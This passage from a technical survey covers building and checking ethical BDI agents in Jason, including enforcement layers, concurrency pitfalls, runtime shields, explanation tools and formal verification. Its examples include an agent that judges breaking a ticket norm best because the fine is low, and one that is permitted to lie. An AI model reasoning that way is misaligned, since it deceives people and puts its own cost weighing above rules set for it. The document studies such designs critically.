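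Malomgré and Simoens tested the design in two demonstrations. The first had no proposer. Its oracle had learned to score positions in a three-dimensional space but wrongly gave credit to 4,927 grid cells away from an expert's path. Twelve rounds of updates removed all of these errors, and the oracle still accepted all 783 cells that it should accept. A simpler method, with corrections of a fixed size, had not finished after 25 rounds.

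The second demonstration is closer to the hospital example and includes norms. Medication advice requires a clinician's review, signs of urgency require escalation, laboratory results require context, and certain unsupported phrases about changing medication are forbidden. The system processed the same 15 cases before and after each of two updates:

| Version | Allowed | Blocked | Sent for review |
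|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6 | 0 | 9 |
| After the first update | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| After the second update | 9 | 6 | 0 |

Malomgré and Simoens report that the final version correctly separated safe from unsafe cases. But the updates were made in response to these same cases, so the result does not show how the system would handle new ones. The oracle was a hand-made stand-in, and the proposer only passed on candidate replies. The updates could also change the uncertainty thresholds, and a looser threshold sends fewer cases for review even if the oracle is no better. Malomgré and Simoens say that the demonstrations do not establish production safety or clinical validity. Before relying on such a layer, a hospital would need clinicians to judge new cases to find out how often it wrongly allows a message.

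## Speed, concurrency, explanation and proof

The hospital assistant's enforcement layer needs a rule for when its safety oracle is slow, and the governor built from Jason agents stalls if one reasoner never replies. Such problems arise whatever ethical theory a system uses. In 2018 Dennis and Fisher listed six practical challenges that would remain, they argue, even if philosophers agreed on what is right:

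- Several objectives: an agent has to weigh ethical considerations against each other and against its task. In one fairly simple case study with GenEth, the principle for comparing actions divided the possible cases into 13 regions.
- Mixed evidence: no single method, such as simulation, can assess every ethical consideration.
- Real time: the agent often has to finish complex reasoning before it is too late to act.
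- Proactivity: the system may have to propose an action itself or find out what someone wants.
- Scrutability: people need to find out how the system reached a decision. They may put up with a satnav that picks odd routes without explanation, but are less likely to accept this from a system that has violated their privacy.
- Verifiability: if a community treats something as a moral value, systems that could seriously damage it deserve the same standard of checking as safety-critical ones.

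Their proposed arbiter assigns these challenges to different components, but they say it solves none of them. The challenges also conflict. For example, a numerical optimiser can handle many objectives, but it makes the system harder to explain and verify. The list leaves out concurrency, which matters on BDI platforms because an agent can pursue several intentions at once.

### How fast an agent can decide

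The time available for ethical reasoning varies widely. The governor that mediates between a patient with Parkinson's disease and a caregiver can take longer than a robot that has to prevent an accident, and a program that advises a committee could take minutes.

At EMAS in 2026, Nazzaro, Gatti and Ferrando presented evidence that unmodified Jason can keep up with fast events. Their Jason agents raced competitively against other cars in a Formula One simulation. Each agent received only short updates, about upcoming curves or nearby cars, for example. It then chose a tactic, such as braking, changing its racing line or overtaking. The simulation handled the physics and low-level controls, and intervened as a last resort to avoid collisions.

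This is weak evidence about ethical checks, because the agents were choosing racing tactics and the most urgent safety decision did not depend on Jason. A racing agent also only has to be quick enough most of the time, since reacting late to a gap loses it a place. A care robot that reacts late may let someone fall, so its designer needs to limit the longest delay.

The study does suggest a fast way to add an ethical check. The team labelled plans with temperaments, such as aggressive or calm, which influenced plan selection without changing the reasoning cycle. A programmer could instead label plans with the ethical concerns they violate, and looking up a label should take little time. Working out the right label can take much longer. The care robot's solver took about 0.23 seconds to choose a meal, in which time a car at 300 km/h would travel 19 metres.

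An agent's speed also depends on how many plans it has to consider. Bordini and colleagues tested this with plans that contain their own subplans and reactions. One agent invited bids from eleven others, in many negotiations at once. Their extended version of Jason was faster than the ordinary one, in which the agent kept testing its plans for handling replies before it had finished sending the invitations. They caution that the gain may be specific to this application. The same structure could reduce the time spent on ethical checks, because the agent would test a rule about health readings only while pursuing a goal that involves them. However, the programmer would have to identify all those goals.

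A designer can also run a slow check in advance and store the result. The agent then only has to look it up, but the result may be out of date by the time the agent acts.

### When another intention changes the situation

Suppose the home-care agent may read out a resident's blood pressure only when she is alone. It has these two plans:

```
+!report(Reading) : alone(resident)
   <- turn_on(speaker); say(Reading).

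+doorbell : visitor_expected
   <- unlock(front_door); greet.
```

Each plan is harmless by itself. But Jason suspends an intention while it waits for an action to finish, and the agent can work on another one in the meantime:

| Step | Reporting intention | Door intention | Resident alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | passes the test, turns on the speaker | | yes |
| 2 | waits for the speaker | unlocks the door | yes |
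| 3 | waits for the speaker | greets the neighbour, who walks in | no |
| 4 | reads out the blood pressure | | no |

The agent breaks the rule in step 4 even though it applied the rule correctly in step 1, and the agent itself let the neighbour in.

One remedy is to label the reporting plan `atomic`. Once a Jason agent starts an atomic plan, it works on no other intention until the plan has finished, so it won't let the neighbour in partway through. It also won't respond to a smoke alarm during that time, and if the plan is waiting for a reply that never arrives, the agent's other intentions are blocked indefinitely. The neighbour may also have her own key, in which case she can still come in while the plan is running.

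The agent can instead test the condition again just before it speaks. If the programmer adds the step `?alone(resident)` before `say(Reading)`, the plan fails when the resident has company. Each extra test takes little time, but the programmer has to put one before every sensitive action and write a plan for each failure. Stopping halfway can also be worse than never starting, for instance when a robot is helping someone out of a chair.

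An interpreter could repeat the tests automatically. Bordini and colleagues designed one that already does something similar for another purpose. In every cycle, it tests whether the agent has achieved any of its current goals and drops those it has. Its designers accept the extra computation because it saves unnecessary actions.

A short atomic plan combines the two remedies:

```
@private[atomic]
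+!say_privately(Reading) : alone(resident) <- say(Reading).
```

The reporting plan would call this plan after turning on the speaker. The agent then tests the condition and starts speaking in the same reasoning cycle, so its other intentions wait only while it speaks one sentence. A way to stop the speaker is still needed in case the neighbour lets herself in during that sentence.

When the two intentions belong to different agents, an atomic plan in one has no effect on the other. OptiMA, which Çalıkyılmaz, Nayak and colleagues presented at EMAS, treats agents' actions like database transactions and uses locks to keep them from interfering with each other. It could make a door agent wait until the reporting agent had released its lock on the room. Waiting slows the system down, but scheduling the transactions in a better order improved performance by up to 45% in the configurations the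 team tested.

### Shields around plans

Programmers can automate the repeated checks by attaching "safety shields" to individual plans, as Ferrando and Cardoso describe in *Failure Handling in BDI Plans via Runtime Enforcement* (2023). The shield checks each step of the plan and its subplans before the agent executes that step. Unlike a context condition, a shield can enforce a rule about the order of events, for instance that the agent must ask for consent before it sends a reading.

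In their example, a rover inspects barrels of nuclear waste at waypoints 1 and 3. The fast route goes through waypoint 2 and the slower one through waypoint 4. The shield on the inspection plan requires low radiation. If the rover detects high radiation at waypoint 2, this happens:

1. The shield makes the plan fail.
2. The agent undoes the plan's actions in reverse order, using a list of opposite actions from the developer. Here it drives back to waypoint 1.
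3. The agent pursues the goal again, but excludes the plan it has already tried. It therefore goes through waypoint 4.

The printed rule for this shield is `G(+rad(low))`, where `G` means "always". Read literally, it requires every event in the plan to be a low radiation reading, so the rover's first movement would violate it. Anyone who reuses the example should forbid high readings instead.

The rover discovers the radiation by driving into it, so the shield shortens the exposure but does not prevent it. In a home, undoing an action may be impossible or harmful. The agent cannot take back a blood-pressure reading that the neighbour has heard. If it undoes unlocking the front door by locking it again, it may trap a visitor who wants to leave.

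A shield alone would not catch the doorbell mistake, because it receives only the steps of its own intention. The programmer would have to add a step to the reporting plan to record who is in the room, much as the rover's plan records the radiation at each waypoint.

The prototype, written for JaCaMo, adds the checks by rewriting the plans and leaves Jason's reasoning cycle unchanged. Rewriting about 1,000 plans took less than half a second. The runtime overhead was noticeable but grew only in proportion to the number of steps checked. Nested plans were slowest when each had its own shield, because every level adds another shield to update.

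### Answering "why this and not that?"

An ethical black box can record what an agent did, but someone still has to find the entries that explain a decision. Two tools from 2026 search such a record, called a trace, to find why a BDI agent did one thing rather than another.

Davies and Esfandiari, in *Ex-Plan*, use the example of a household robot whose owner wants a beer. The robot orders some online, and the owner asks why it did not get one from the fridge. Ex-Plan answers in four steps:

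1. It finds the plan that led to the order. This plan requires the robot to be at the fridge and the fridge to have no beer.
2. It searches the plan library for a plan that contains the expected action, getting a beer. If there are several, it takes the one whose conditions are most similar to those of the first plan.
3. It lists the conditions that only the second plan has, such as that beer is available.
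4. For each of these, it looks for the last event before the choice that made the condition false. Here, the robot removed its belief that beer was available when it reached the fridge.

*AgentSpeaX*, by Winikoff, Daoui and colleagues, answers "why" questions with a set of factors, each with a time. A factor can be a goal, a belief or a "valuing", meaning a preference for one plan over another. A cleaning robot asked why it picked up some garbage might answer that it believed there was garbage at its location, wanted to take it to the bin, and preferred this to exploring further. If the question names an alternative, AgentSpeaX removes the factors that would have supported the alternative equally well. Agents can also question each other by sending an `AskWhy` message. In the case study, the team converted Jason's trace for the explainer by hand because the conversion program was unfinished.

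Whether either tool could report an ethical reason depends on where the rule is in the program. Suppose the nephew asks why the home-care agent requested the resident's consent instead of sending him the reading. If the rule is in a context condition, AgentSpeaX can report that the conditions for sending did not hold, but not whether the resident refused or nobody had asked her. Ex-Plan would identify consent as a missing condition, but if she had never given it, step 4 would find nothing because no event would have removed it. Neither answer would mention privacy unless the programmer had used the word in the name of a belief or plan.

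The tools have more difficulty explaining a choice between several applicable plans when an ethical rule determines the choice, as in Ethan. Davies and Esfandiari acknowledge that Ex-Plan cannot explain such a choice unless the platform records the reason. AgentSpeaX can report a recorded preference, but not the basis for it. It also does not trace conclusions that depend on rules with negation, such as the `best` rule of the agent that travels without a ticket. AgentSpeaX could therefore report that violating the norm was the best option, but not that this was because the expected fine was low.

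Developers can fill this gap by having the ethical component record its comparisons, as the NAO robot's black box did. This record is essential when the check runs outside Jason, because Jason's trace would show only that an action failed. *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (2026) applies the same kind of contrast to agents that reason about policies, though each question can concern only one action.

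Preferences are worth recording because people seem to want explanations that include them. *Evaluating a Mechanism for Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour* (Winikoff and Sidorenko, 2023) reports a survey in which participants were particularly likely to prefer explanations that included valuings. The paper also found evidence that single-factor explanations were too short. But a full explanation can be too long. According to Davies and Esfandiari's summary of *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026), answers that addressed only the contrast were much shorter, and people preferred them in some scenarios. In some cases, a full explanation left people less confident in the system than no explanation did. Lower confidence may be warranted, though, if the explanation reveals that the agent acted for a bad reason.

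*Explaining BDI agent behaviour through dialogue* (Dennis and Oren, 2022) proposes a method for cases where a person and an agent disagree about what happened. The two gradually reveal their versions of events to each other. Through this exchange, a resident might discover that the agent never received her refusal.

A language model could turn a trace into ordinary prose, but the prose may be inaccurate. *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (2026) describes a method that first builds a structured report from the trace. These reports were substantially more faithful to the trace than reports from a language model prompted directly. Human evaluators also judged narratives based on the structured reports to be more faithful and complete.

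### Which properties to prove

Developers would like to prove before deployment that an agent always does the right thing. But Dennis and Fisher pointed out in 2024 that nobody can state this as a formal property while people disagree about what is right. Their example of such disagreement is the runaway trolley that will kill five people unless someone diverts it towards one.

They therefore recommend two separate checks, which engineers would call verification and validation. Verification tests whether the program applies its ethical theory correctly, and validation tests whether it has the right rules. The smart home that would not evacuate people from a fire would have passed verification but failed validation.

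Moral rules make awkward properties for verification because they can conflict, and then no agent can satisfy them all. Mermet and Simon (2016), in *Formal Verification of Ethical Properties in Multiagent Systems*, solve this by turning an ordering of the rules into properties that an agent can satisfy. In their method, a moral rule specifies which values a variable may have in a given context. If the higher-priority rule allows the values in set H and the other allows those in set L, the properties for a variable *v* are:

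```
if the higher rule applies:                        v is in H
if only the lower rule applies:                    v is in L
if both apply and H and L have values in common:   v is in both
```

In their main example, agent C cannot attend a meeting and has to give agents A and B a reason. Not hurting the listener has priority over telling the truth. The true reason may be that C has a date with A's wife, that C is ill, that A is bad at organising meetings, or that C had an accident in a car borrowed from B. The first and third would hurt A, and the last would hurt B. Mermet and Simon work out what C may tell A, and the same formulas determine what it may tell B:

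| True reason | C may tell A | C may tell B |
|---|---|---|
| Date with A's wife | illness or the accident | the date |
| Illness | illness | illness |
| A organises badly | illness or the accident | A organises badly |
| Accident in B's car | the accident | any of the other three |

As intended, C may lie only when the truth would hurt the listener. But under the first row, C must also tell B about the date with A's wife, because this does not hurt B. A proof would confirm that C follows its rules, but A might still hear about the date from B.

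Mermet and Simon use a theorem prover, which derives the properties from a formal description of the agent. This avoids exploring every run, which took days for the NAO robot's ethical layer with three tasks. But if the prover finds no proof, the property may be false or just too hard to prove, whereas a model checker that finds a violation can show the run where it occurs. Developers also have to describe the agent in the method's own formal language, so they cannot apply the method directly to a Jason program.

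The rules can restrict only one variable at a time, so they cannot express, for instance, that a car on ice should take sharper turns more slowly. In *Formal verification of moral values in MAS*, Bonnet, Mermet and Simon later added a system of values to the ordering of moral rules.

A proof may no longer apply after someone changes the rules. Dennis and Fisher suggest that an agent learning its users' preferences could store them as explicit rules, recheck itself against standard scenarios, and flag any preferences that seem contrary to standard ethics. At EMAS in 2026, Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues presented a tool that updates the written case for a system's safety whenever the system's formal specification or verification results change. They demonstrated it on a nuclear inspection robot, but only for the design phase.

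The exact wording of a property also matters. The home-care agent with the doorbell problem satisfies the property "the agent selects the reporting plan only when it believes the resident is alone", but violates "the agent speaks only when it believes the resident is alone". A model checker that tried the doorbell at every possible moment would find the run in which the neighbour hears the reading.

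As with Ethan, a proof would cover only what the agent believes. If its camera misses a neighbour standing in the doorway, the agent will read out the blood pressure without violating either property, so the developer also has to test the camera in real homes.
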